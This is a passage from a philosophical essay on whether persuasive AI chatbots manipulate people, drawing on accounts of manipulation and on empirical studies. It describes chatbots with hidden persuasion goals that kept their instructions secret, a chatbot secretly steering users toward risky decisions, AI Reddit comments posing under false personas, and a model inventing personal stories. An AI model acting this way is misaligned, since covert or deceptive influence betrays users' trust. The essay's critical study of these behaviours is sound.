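Sarah Buss doubts that any of this takes away a person's autonomy. Victims of manipulation still make their own choices, and manipulators usually rely on this. Renzo develops the point with two more versions of the bomb case. In one, a trick of the light produces Bianca's evidence. In the other, Al makes a reasonable mistake and gives her the evidence in good faith. She deliberates in the same way in all three versions, so if Al's deception destroyed her autonomy, the trick of the light would destroy it too.

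One could answer Buss by widening the notion of autonomy, since a person with false beliefs is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen. Renzo instead concedes that Bianca's capacity to choose is intact, but argues that Al has wronged her and therefore owes it to her to bear the harm from her mistake where he can.

Renzo's answer fits political persuasion better because it doesn't depend on Ruth's having acquired a false belief. If an internet search had happened to show her only articles about the cost of aid, she might also have moved from 6 to 5, but she would have had nobody to complain about. So her objection to the chatbot has to be that someone picked a conclusion in advance and arranged what she would consider so that her own thinking would lead her to it. She can't object that the chatbot took away her power to choose.

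### Which reasons count

Hanna, Gorin and Renzo all rely on some idea of responding well to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several kinds of reasons, including moral, prudential, subjective and objective ones, and describes this variety as a problem that such accounts have yet to solve.

A reason for wanting people to support a policy isn't necessarily a reason for the policy itself. Walter hoped to reduce polarization, and if Americans would be better off less divided, that is a reason to want Ruth at 4, but not a reason to think the current level of aid is right. Similarly, a doctor may have good reason to want an anxious patient to believe that an operation will succeed, but the patient's anxiety is no evidence that it will. A persuader could tell Ruth that a less divided country would be worth shifting her position somewhat, and she could weigh that. If he argues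 about NATO and the budget without telling her this, he is changing her view for a reason he hasn't given her.

The relevant reasons are therefore those that bear on how much aid to give. Some depend on facts and others on Ruth's values, so two people may weigh all of them properly and still disagree.

### Good arguments chosen to reach a target

The selection of arguments can go wrong even when every argument is sound. Suppose Ruth had picked 7 on the aid scale and Carl 1. The chatbot gives Ruth only arguments against more aid and Carl only arguments against less. Each argument is accurate and relevant, and the chatbot stops when either reaches 4.

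All the arguments on both lists, weighed together, support some position b. A persuader guided by those arguments would try to bring both Ruth and Carl to b. The chatbot tries to bring them to 4, whatever b is. If b is 6, Ruth should move down one point and Carl should move up five. The chatbot tries to move each of them three points, which would take Ruth two points too far and leave Carl two points short. If b is 2, the errors are reversed. The chatbot leads them to the right position only if b is 4, and then only by coincidence.

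Because people's values differ, b may differ too. After considering everything, Ruth might settle at 6 because she cares most about deterring invasions, and Carl at 3 because he cares most about spending at home. A persuader who followed the reasons would have to leave them three points apart instead of bringing both to 4.

Breakey calls a close relative of this "rational manipulation". In his example, Anna is arguing for a strongly pro-choice position on abortion. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob hesitate. She thinks he would be wrong to hesitate, so she keeps them to herself. Breakey sets five conditions:

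1. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of a thesis.
2. She sincerely believes that the thesis is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate evidence that he might count against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this evidence out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Ruth's chatbot meets the first and third conditions, because the share of GDP, which is on its list for Carl, would help her judge whether $175 billion is a lot. It nearly meets the fourth, because Walter divided the arguments by the direction in which they push people's opinions.

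The second condition is more doubtful, because Walter chose option 4 as the midpoint of the scale. Breakey notes that an argument can be wrong without meeting all five of his conditions, and failing this one makes things worse. Anna can at least say she was leading Bob to what she believed was the truth.

The best defence of the chatbot concerns the fifth condition. Breakey exempts lawyers, politicians and salespeople because their listeners know they are hearing one side and can look elsewhere for the other. Ruth's chatbot told her its preferred option straight away, so she could expect it to argue against a large increase. But she had no reason to suspect it was making the opposite case to other people.

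Breakey also excuses persuaders who run out of time or who omit evidence they know the listener already has. The chatbot asked Ruth for her reasons first. If she answered that aid costs a tiny fraction of the economy, the chatbot did her no harm by leaving the figure out. But if she had never heard the figure, lack of time doesn't excuse the omission, because six minutes was long enough to add a sentence about it.

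Someone might object that good teachers choose their arguments in the same way. A teacher who hears a student defend more aid will argue against it, and will argue for it with the next student. But the teacher has succeeded if the first student still wants more aid and can defend that view better, whereas Walter's chatbot would have failed with the same outcome.

Gorin's account most clearly supports calling Ruth's chatbot manipulative, because the chatbot's target did not depend on the merits of aid. Hanna's account probably does not apply, unless a slanted selection of good arguments counts as a non-rational means. On Renzo's account, the answer depends on what Walter intended. He wanted Ruth to move to 4. If he also thought that 4 was at least as well supported as her own position, he was not trying to make her respond badly to her reasons.

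On its own, Gorin's test counts too much as manipulation. A defence lawyer also argues for acquittal whether or not the reasons support it, and a speaker in a debating club defends whichever side the organisers assign. Breakey's fifth condition explains why we don't mind, since everyone in the room knows what the speaker is doing. The most defensible version of the view combines the two, holding that choosing good reasons to reach a fixed target is manipulative when the listener has no good reason to expect it.

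A persuader can easily avoid this problem by giving everyone the arguments on both sides. In Walter's second experiment, doing this worked at least as well as the chatbot.

### The mediator and the role partner

The Habermas Machine also selects what people read in order to get their agreement. But a group statement is supposed to express what the members can accept, so their likely agreement is a proper reason for choosing it. Ruth's likely agreement is no reason to think that the current level of aid is best. The members' reasons can also change the outcome, because the machine redrafts the statement in response to their critiques. The chatbot's conclusion was fixed, so Ruth's objections could change only which arguments it used.

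The mediator is harder to defend when people treat its statement as an argument about the issue. Tessler's participants changed their minds on some questions after reading statements that the machine had selected for their appeal, without checking any facts. The team can still be defended under Gorin's definition, which requires a deliberate failure to track reasons, because it had not trained the machine to change anyone's views. This defence would be weaker for an organisation that knew the machine could change people's views and used it for that purpose.

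For a role partner, the relevant reasons are facts about what members of a party believe. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, random assignment determined whether the chatbot agreed with a participant. Someone who hears that many Republicans agree with her will reasonably think better of Republicans, but the chatbot would have told her this even if hardly any of them agreed. In Renzo's terms, she has an apparent reason that may or may not match a real one.

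The role partner that Lira Luttges and colleagues built does better on this test. Its answers were inaccurate, but they were meant to represent what a typical member of the party thinks.

### How AI researchers adopted the distinction

AI researchers took the contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation largely from philosophy and medical ethics. In 2024, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* drew on the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who separates influence that bypasses reason from influence that counters it. When influence counters reason, the person is aware of the desire or emotion that moves her against her considered judgment. A guilt trip can therefore count as manipulation even if the victim never stopped thinking.

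The chapter on influence in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by El-Sayed, Brown, Keeling and colleagues, likewise treats rational persuasion as generally unproblematic because it respects autonomy. They make exceptions for persuasion that causes harm and, possibly, for life-changing choices such as whether to become a parent, where people may have a right to discover for themselves who they will become. They add that openness about a system's goals supports rational persuasion only if it is "full and non-selective". Ruth's chatbot fails this standard because it disclosed the option it favoured but not the plan to bring everyone to that option.

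Later that year, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considered autonomy as a general goal for persuasive AI, meaning the AI would help people reach conclusions they would endorse as their own. The paper also warned that a model might override what people want now in favor of what it predicts will be good for them, which could be a more insidious kind of manipulation.

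Some recent uses of the distinction are less careful. Google DeepMind (2026), in a summary for the public, describes beneficial persuasion as using facts to help people make choices in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting their vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Each definition combines a method with a result, so neither covers the use of a trick to bring about a good result, which is what critics suspect well-meaning persuaders of doing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics, gives emotional framing as an example of how influence can avoid deliberate scrutiny, which leaves it open to the old objection about health warnings.

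Some researchers now include the distinction in the values they want a model to learn. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists manipulation separately from people's capacity to form their own beliefs. The entry on manipulation recommends transparent argument and counterevidence, while the entry on forming beliefs rules out "undisclosed nudging toward conclusions". Ruth's chatbot followed the first entry by giving her counterevidence, but it arguably violated the second by concealing its plan for everyone else.

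Two entries are useful because a single conversation may not reveal the problem. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* defines manipulation as a property of a model's outputs. A reviewer who checked the chatbot's messages to Ruth one by one would find accurate facts and relevant arguments. The reviewer would also have to read Carl's conversation or the system prompt to discover how the chatbot had selected them.

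## The view that manipulation is hidden influence

Ruth could not see the instructions that gave her one list of arguments and Carl another. Some philosophers think an influence is manipulative because it is concealed in this way, rather than because it damages the person's reasoning. Someone who knows how another person is trying to influence her can take that into account. She can discount what she hears, ask questions or walk away. She can't respond in these ways to an influence she doesn't know about.

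### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that a manipulated person doesn't know, or doesn't understand, how someone is affecting her choices. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, apply a similar idea to the internet. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They call an influence covert if people aren't conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it.

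This definition fits influences that people rarely notice. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if a surgeon tells them that 90% of patients survive it than if she tells them that 10% die. A patient who agrees will probably explain his decision by citing the survival rate, not the wording. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. Autonomy may require people to reflect critically on what moves them, and they can't reflect on an influence they haven't noticed.

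Accurate and well-meant influence can be covert too. Suppose Carl thinks he should drink less. Some of his friends know this and post true articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. Carl then drinks less, as he already thought he should. Defenders of the view still call this manipulation, because his friends secretly arranged what he would think about.

Alan Strudler's version is narrower. He describes a manipulator as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If Carl would have read the articles and cut down even if he had known about the plan, Strudler's description doesn't fit his friends, because their secrecy made no difference. For Ware and for Susser and his co-authors, it is enough that the influence is hidden, but Strudler's description applies only if the influence worked because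 it was hidden. One can test this by telling people about the influence and seeing whether it still works. Strudler offers his description as sufficient for manipulation, so an influence that doesn't fit it may still be manipulative.

The main objection to all these versions is that a lot of manipulation happens in the open. A teenager might ask his parents for a new phone every evening for a month until they give in. They know what he wants and how he is trying to get it, but many people would say that he manipulated them. Many would say the same of adolescents who openly press a friend to smoke.

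Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield try to rescue the view by arguing that the manipulator's intentions are what is hidden. Belohrad argues that manipulators always pretend to have intentions that differ from their real ones. Othello knows that Iago is advising him, but thinks that the advice comes from a friend. This matters because people examine advice less carefully when they are mistaken about what the adviser wants. Whitfield argues that manipulators use methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions toward the other person.

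However, the teenager's intentions are as plain as his methods. Whitfield replies that the manipulator only needs plausible deniability, and perhaps the teenager could say that he was just asking. According to the encyclopedia, this is probably not enough, because nagging and peer pressure seem to work, and to count as manipulation, whether or not anyone could deny their purpose.

Some defenders of this view deny that open nagging is manipulation. They say the teenager coerced the parents if the parents couldn't resist, and that otherwise the parents gave in for a poor reason they fully understood, such as wanting a quiet evening. This keeps the definition only by classing nagging as either coercion or ordinary persuasion, and nagging doesn't look much like either. It is simpler to treat concealment as one of several ways to manipulate people, as Strudler does. Nagging then poses no problem,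 and we can ask what any AI system hid and whether hiding it mattered.

### Four things an AI can disclose

People who call for transparency may want to know whether a system is an AI, who runs it, what its goal is, or which technique it is using. Someone can know one of these without knowing the others.

Ruth knew that she was talking to an AI, but knowing who ran it could also have mattered to her. Walter suggests that public institutions such as the Library of Congress, or Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, could offer depolarizing chatbots. If the same messages came from a foreign government's chatbot, Ruth would have good reason to check them more carefully.

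Ruth knew only part of the aim. The chatbot told her that it favoured option 4, but not that it wanted everyone to choose it, or that Walter hoped this would reduce polarization. She also didn't know that its instructions were to get her to like the chatbot by the end. This omission may be the most serious on Whitfield's definition, because it concerns an intention toward Ruth herself, and a friendly manner is easy to mistake for politeness. She didn't know the technique either, which was to choose arguments according to her starting position.

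The supposedly neutral ethics coach in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* hid even the direction in which it was trying to move people's views. It therefore comes close to Belohrad's description of someone whose real intentions differ from the ones they display.

The mediator's influence is less hidden. Tessler's participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could see from the voting that the aim was to find one the group would support. But they couldn't tell from the few candidate statements they read that an election among simulated voters had already eliminated the rest. An organisation that ran such sessions because they tend to move people toward the majority would also have that aim to disclose.

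For the role partner, the technique matters most. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants knew that a chatbot was speaking for a party, but not that it had been assigned at random to agree or disagree with them. If Ruth learned this, she would no longer treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence about Republicans. Any warmth she felt because of that evidence therefore depended on her not knowing about the random assignment, which is Strudler's condition.

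The human persuaders in Walter's second experiment are a nearly pure case of a hidden aim, since he told them not to lie and not to disclose their goal. He told the receivers, the people they were trying to persuade, to have a civil discussion with someone who disagreed. The receivers therefore expected to hear a different opinion, but they thought they were having an ordinary exchange of views when the other person was being paid to move them to a fixed position in the middle. The persuaders weren't even arguing for their own position, since nobody in the experiment had started there.

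Belohrad and Whitfield could call this attempted manipulation even if every sentence was true. The experiment can't show whether Strudler's condition was met, because it included no persuaders who disclosed their goal. The receivers might object whether or not it was met, because they explained their views to someone they thought was doing the same but who was looking for a way to change those views.

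### Labels, warnings and exposed tactics

The simplest disclosure is a label saying that an AI wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

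Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was about a tenth of a point. People who thought a human expert had written the text moved about one point further than those with the AI label, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so most of them had noticed it. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate they thought the text was. Gallegos and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about three points, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

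Conversations seem to work the same way. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports a study of 955 people in which GPT-4o argued against a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief that the participant held. The conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised GPT-4o as an AI. Disclosure might even help a persuader. Walsh (2025) points out in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that arguments people tune out from a human may seem more credible from a machine.

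These results concern only the first of the four disclosures. In the labelling study, the text openly recommended a policy, so all three groups could see its purpose. An "AI" label doesn't show readers what the author wants or has left out.

Warnings about persuasion have a much larger effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each talked to a chatbot instructed to change their view on a political topic. Some of them first read a short notice that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

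In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Some of them read a more specific warning, which combined the general notice with a description of the view the chatbot would promote, for example that it had instructions to persuade them to agree with a statement about family ties.

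Across both experiments, people who had read no warning moved about 8.4 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction. Warnings cut this shift by 48%, give or take about eleven percentage points. Naming the chatbot's direction in the warning made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

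The strongest disclosure exposes the technique during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. Half of the participants had an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on the window tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a tag highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be affecting the reader and identified the hidden aim.

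Participants without these disclosures moved 15.3 points out of 100 toward the belief the chatbot was promoting. Participants with the disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

However, this tool relied on access to the chatbot's plans. The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read that choice. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. For now, a user can't count on an independent tool to reveal a chatbot's technique unless the chatbot's operator cooperates.

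### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure the topic came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied hidden persuasion in everyday use. They built an AI assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

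One group of 1,422 people got an assistant with an extra instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the topic fitted naturally. If someone asked about losing a job to automation, for instance, it might mention basic income and add a reason for or against it. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

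After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had shifted opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. An index that combined three questions did show an effect of the hidden arguments, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The twentyfold difference in persuasion can't be attributed to openness alone, because the two groups also heard very different amounts of argument. The hidden assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. Where it did come up, the sentences about it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time they measured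 their effect.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a chatbot with a hidden aim can persuade people if they talk about the subject for long enough. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, it had secret instructions to defend social media as good for mental health, to phrase web searches to find supporting evidence, and never to reveal its leaning. For others, it had instructions to cover both sides. Among the 2,922 people who answered the survey, the secretly one-sided assistant moved opinion about five times as far as the hidden arguments about basic income did. The effect was still visible after three weeks but had disappeared after nine.

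The assistant that argued about basic income is a clear case of covert influence as Susser and his co-authors define it, because its users couldn't easily have found out what it was doing. In the team's tests, the default model kept its instructions confidential when asked about them. A second model checked whether each mention of basic income sounded natural, and if a closing paragraph sounded forced, the system deleted it before the user saw it. The users did know from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which a real company's customers might not know.

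They agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were slightly less willing to recommend it. People who had the open conversation were far more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet they changed their minds much more, so noticing the attempt evidently didn't prevent it from working.

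### When people would have been persuaded anyway

If people move just as far after a disclosure, the influence didn't depend on their ignorance of the disclosed fact. That seems to be true of the AI label. It is also partly true of Ruth's chatbot, since about a third of its users moved toward the middle even though they knew which option it favoured. But they didn't know about the two lists of arguments, and we can't tell from Walter's experiment whether they would have moved if they had. Someone could test this by showing half of the participants the system prompt first.

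If the results were the same in both halves, Strudler's description would not fit, but that wouldn't mean the chatbot was entitled to keep its plan secret. A surgeon who operates without asking has wronged her patient even if he would certainly have agreed, because the decision was his to make. Similarly, it was up to Ruth whether to spend six minutes with a machine that was trying to move everyone to the same point.

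Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025. On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators knew about the experiment.

The users had asked strangers to change their minds, so the attempt to persuade them was not hidden. The researchers concealed that the comments came from an AI and that a university was behind them and measuring how well they worked. Some accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These personas make the experiment a case of plain deception as well as hidden influence, because readers may reasonably give weight to lived experience.

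In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, and they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. But they argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), opens with experts' warnings that malicious actors could use AI to create deceptive content and manipulate public opinion.

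Disclosure would have made the study difficult because the forum didn't allow AI-written comments, so its moderators would probably have removed any that carried a label. It might not have weakened the arguments, since labels made little difference to persuasion in the study by Gallegos and colleagues. For the comments that didn't rely on a false persona, secrecy may have mattered mainly because it gave the researchers access to people who had chosen a forum without AI.

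This helps explain why the university and the moderators were arguing about different things. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but said the project had produced important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal. The moderators' main complaint was that nobody had asked them. One told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. Showing that the comments caused little distress doesn't answer that complaint.

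The concealment also affected people who had never read the comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs a Cornell University research lab that studies online communities, asked whether people on the forum could still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they couldn't. If they become suspicious, honest human members will find it harder to persuade anyone. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the faculty's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities in advance.

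### When disclosure weakens the influence

Warnings reduced persuasion by about half in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. People were warned that the chatbot might have a motive, and also that it might be wrong. Someone who then doubted an accurate statistic was reacting to the possibility of error, so we can't conclude that the chatbot's secrecy had made the statistic convincing. Nor can we conclude that half of the original effect depended on people's ignorance and was therefore manipulative in Strudler's sense.

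How people should respond to a warning depends on what they had inferred before it. Suppose there are ten important facts about aid to Ukraine, five for increasing it and five against. If a neutral source picked three at random, all three would be against increasing aid only one time in twelve. If Ruth heard three such facts from a source she took to be neutral, she could reasonably suspect that the evidence as a whole leaned against increasing aid. But a persuader who picks only from the five facts against will produce this result every time, so she can infer nothing from it about the other seven facts.

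Once Ruth learns how the chatbot selected its facts, she should therefore stop drawing an inference from the pattern. But she should still take the three facts into account, because they are as true and relevant as before. If she is reasoning well, she may still change her view, though less than she would have without the warning, and she will want to know what the chatbot left out. She will dismiss the three facts as well if she has merely become suspicious.

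A smaller shift in opinion could come from either reaction, and the experiments give mixed evidence about which was more common. The general warning worked about as well as the one that named the chatbot's direction. Naming the direction therefore seems to have added nothing, which points to suspicion. But people may have worked out the direction themselves once the chatbot began to disagree with them. Their trust in AI as a whole also stayed stable, which suggests they hadn't become suspicious of everything it produces.

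*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* examined how people responded to the disclosures by classifying all 1,927 messages from participants who had the tool. In 28% of the messages, people argued with the content of the advice, for instance by questioning its logic or describing how their own situation differed. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. This looks more like reasoning than blanket distrust. But they asked for another perspective in only 5.5% of the messages, and for sources in about 1%. The study didn't classify messages from people without the tool, who may have argued just as much.

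A more basic problem is that the chatbot in this experiment always served a harmful purpose. Anyone who rejected all of its advice ended up better protected than someone who weighed it carefully, so the 78% reduction doesn't show whether people had become more discerning. To find out, researchers would have to give the same warning to people talking to an accurate and balanced chatbot. If the warning reduced how much those people learned, it would have made them suspicious of good information as well as bad. Orchinik and Rand themselves call for research on how warnings affect socially beneficial persuasion.

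For a midpoint persuader, this matters more than the size of the drop. Suppose Ruth reads the system prompt, asks for the arguments on Carl's list, weighs them against the ones she has already heard, and stays at 6. The chatbot has failed by Walter's measure, but her opinion is better informed than if it had moved her to 5. If she instead reads the prompt, closes the window and refuses to believe that aid has cost $175 billion, she still stays at 6, but she knows less than she could have because of the disclosure.

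## The view that manipulation is trickery

According to the trickery view, manipulating someone means deliberately getting them to believe, feel or focus on something in a way that falls short of the proper standard. If Ruth refuses to believe that aid has cost $175 billion, she makes a mistake, because the figure is correct. But on this view she hasn't been manipulated, because nobody led her into the mistake on purpose.

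Robert Goodin proposed a simple version of this view in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's "putative will", roughly what we can presume she wants. The second question explains why a stage magician doesn't manipulate an audience that came to be fooled.

Deception produces false beliefs, but a guilt trip can work without any. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) therefore widened the idea, arguing that beliefs, desires and emotions all have norms and that a manipulator tries to make another person's violate them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. If Irving makes Tonya feel guilty when she has done nothing wrong, her guilt is faulty even if she has all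 the facts right.

Claudia Mills describes this trickery in terms of reasons. In her account, a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones.

On this view, we can check each of Ruth's mental states for faults. Her new beliefs about the cost of aid are true. If the chatbot made her afraid of a wider war, the fear is appropriate to the extent that the danger is real. Her attention is more likely to be faulty, since the chatbot directed it only to the drawbacks of sending more aid. We should also check what she came to believe about the chatbot and why it favoured option 4.

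### Charm, nagging and weakness of will

Charm is hard to explain on the trickery view. If Irving is so delightful that Tonya wants to please him, she need not believe anything false, and liking a likeable person isn't obviously a fault. Ruth may have liked her chatbot, as Walter intended. A defender of the view can say that her liking becomes a problem once it makes the arguments seem stronger than they are. This reply is reasonable, but it places the fault in how she judges the arguments, so charm wouldn't be manipulative by itself. Walter's second experiment provides little evidence that charm had this effect, since people who enjoyed the conversation more were no more likely to change their answers.

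Nagging is even harder to explain as trickery. The teenager who asks his parents for a phone every evening doesn't give them any false beliefs or disguise a bad argument as a good one. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that such pressure works only if people act against their own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. The parents think the phone should wait, but on the thirtieth evening they are tired and give in. They have made a mistake in what they chose, just as a deceived person makes a mistake in what she believes. Noggle concludes that manipulation is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake, and he developed this "Mistake Account" in his 2025 book.

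The account assumes that pressure always works through weakness of will, which is open to doubt. Some parents might calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. They would not be acting against their judgment, but many people would still say that their son had manipulated them. Noggle could reply that the son was at least trying to wear them down, which is enough if manipulation requires only an attempt to cause a mistake. But a son who simply wanted to make refusing more trouble than it was worth would not have been trying to cause a mistake.

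### Whose standard of "faulty" counts

For Mills, people manipulate only if they know that the reasons they offer are bad. In his 1996 paper, Noggle likewise judges the influenced person's state of mind by the influencer's own standards. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, based only on whether the belief is actually false or the reason bad.

Each standard handles some cases better than the other. Suppose a friend who sincerely believes in astrology warns Carl not to sign a contract this month. The reason is bad, but the friend is mistaken rather than manipulative, so the influencer's standard gives the better answer. Now suppose a man who sincerely believes that mothers should stay at home makes his wife feel guilty whenever she leaves for the office. By his standards, her guilt is appropriate. Most people would still call this a guilt trip, but it counts as manipulation only under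 the objective standard.

Anne Barnhill suggests that our use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point. Werner (2024) argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that a theory built around the influencer must consider whether the influencer's ideas about how the other person ought to be are valid.

The choice of standard has odd consequences for an AI. The researchers assigned the chatbots' positions in a prompt and could have assigned the same model the opposite ones. If such a system has no convictions of its own, it can't offer a reason that it knows to be bad, so by Mills's definition it never manipulates anyone, even if it invents a statistic.

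But a system without convictions can't offer a reason that it accepts either. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy that forbid persuaders to appeal to reasons they don't accept or to emotions they don't share. Such a system would violate the condition about reasons with every argument it made, including the good ones, though it would always pass Mills's test.

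It makes more sense to treat the people who instruct the system as the influencers. Walter wrote the two lists of arguments, so we can ask whether he accepted what was on them. This works less well for arguments that a model composes during a conversation, because the people who instructed it may never have seen them. For those, we have to fall back on the objective standard and check whether the statements are true and the conclusion follows.

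### Using reasons one doesn't accept

Walter's chatbot seems to break Dowding's condition, because it argues as if aid is expensive when it talks to Ruth and cheap when it talks to Carl. Someone could sincerely accept that the sum is large in dollars and small as a share of the economy, but that person could tell both Ruth and Carl both facts.

A strict reading of the condition also excludes some honest arguments. Suppose Carl cares most about American jobs and is talking to a woman who thinks deterring invasions matters far more. She might say, "Jobs aren't my main concern, but they are yours, and Europe buys $347 billion of our exports." She is arguing for her own conclusion from a premise she doesn't share. This isn't trickery, because she doesn't pretend to have Carl's priorities, and she believes that anyone who has them has a reason to care about stability in Europe.

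The argument would become a trick if she pretended to share his concern so that he would trust her, or if she privately thought a war in Ukraine would make no difference to those exports. The condition should therefore be a little weaker than Dowding's. Persuaders may argue from premises they reject, provided they think the conclusion follows and don't pretend to accept the premises.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that argued from other people's premises. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. Everyone first completed a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Progressives tend to emphasise the first two, and conservatives often prioritise the other three. The researchers prompted the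 model to act as an expert persuader and to frame its case in terms of the values each person held most strongly.

The conversations lasted about six exchanges. They raised warmth toward transgender people by four or five points out of 100, but a week later the difference was no longer reliably distinguishable from zero.

The example conversations that Crabtree and colleagues print include both honest and dubious tailoring. In one, a participant says that he believes in traditional values and natural roles. The chatbot replies that some people see transgender individuals as part of a natural diversity within "a divine order", and asks how this relates to his values. It attributes the belief to "some people" and doesn't claim to share it. In another conversation, the chatbot urges a participant to contact lawmakers and begins "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", which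 presents it as a fellow believer. If the chatbot has no beliefs about fairness, this is false, and the phrase serves only to make the request seem to come from an ally.

The prompt's use of personal stories is more troubling. The model was instructed to build understanding through shared values or personal stories, which it would have to simulate. In one printed example, the chatbot mentions a mother who said that supporting her transgender son had brought them closer. A reader will assume that this woman exists. If the model made her up, the reader now has a false belief, and the story is deceptive by the objective standard even if many real mothers would say the same. The researchers' good intentions and belief in the cause don't change this.

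The chatbot tailored its arguments much less than it was instructed to. Crabtree and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate how much the chatbot stressed each moral concern. In about nine out of ten conversations, the chatbot stressed fairness most, whatever the participant's own priorities were. It responded a little to differences between participants, but going from the lowest possible loyalty score to the highest raised its emphasis on loyalty by only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It used both of a participant's main concerns in 36% of conversations, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%.

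Most participants heard an argument from fairness, which people who support transgender rights generally accept themselves. The chatbot largely met Dowding's condition because it did not follow its instructions.

Persuaders may not lose much by being sincere. Participants warmed more when the chatbot's framing was closer to their own values, by about two points for each ten-point rise in the matching score. But Crabtree and colleagues didn't assign the degree of matching at random, so some other feature of those conversations may explain the difference. They also had no group that heard a generic argument. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* made that comparison on other topics and found no evidence that customised messages persuaded people more than a single generic one.

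### True and false impressions of opponents

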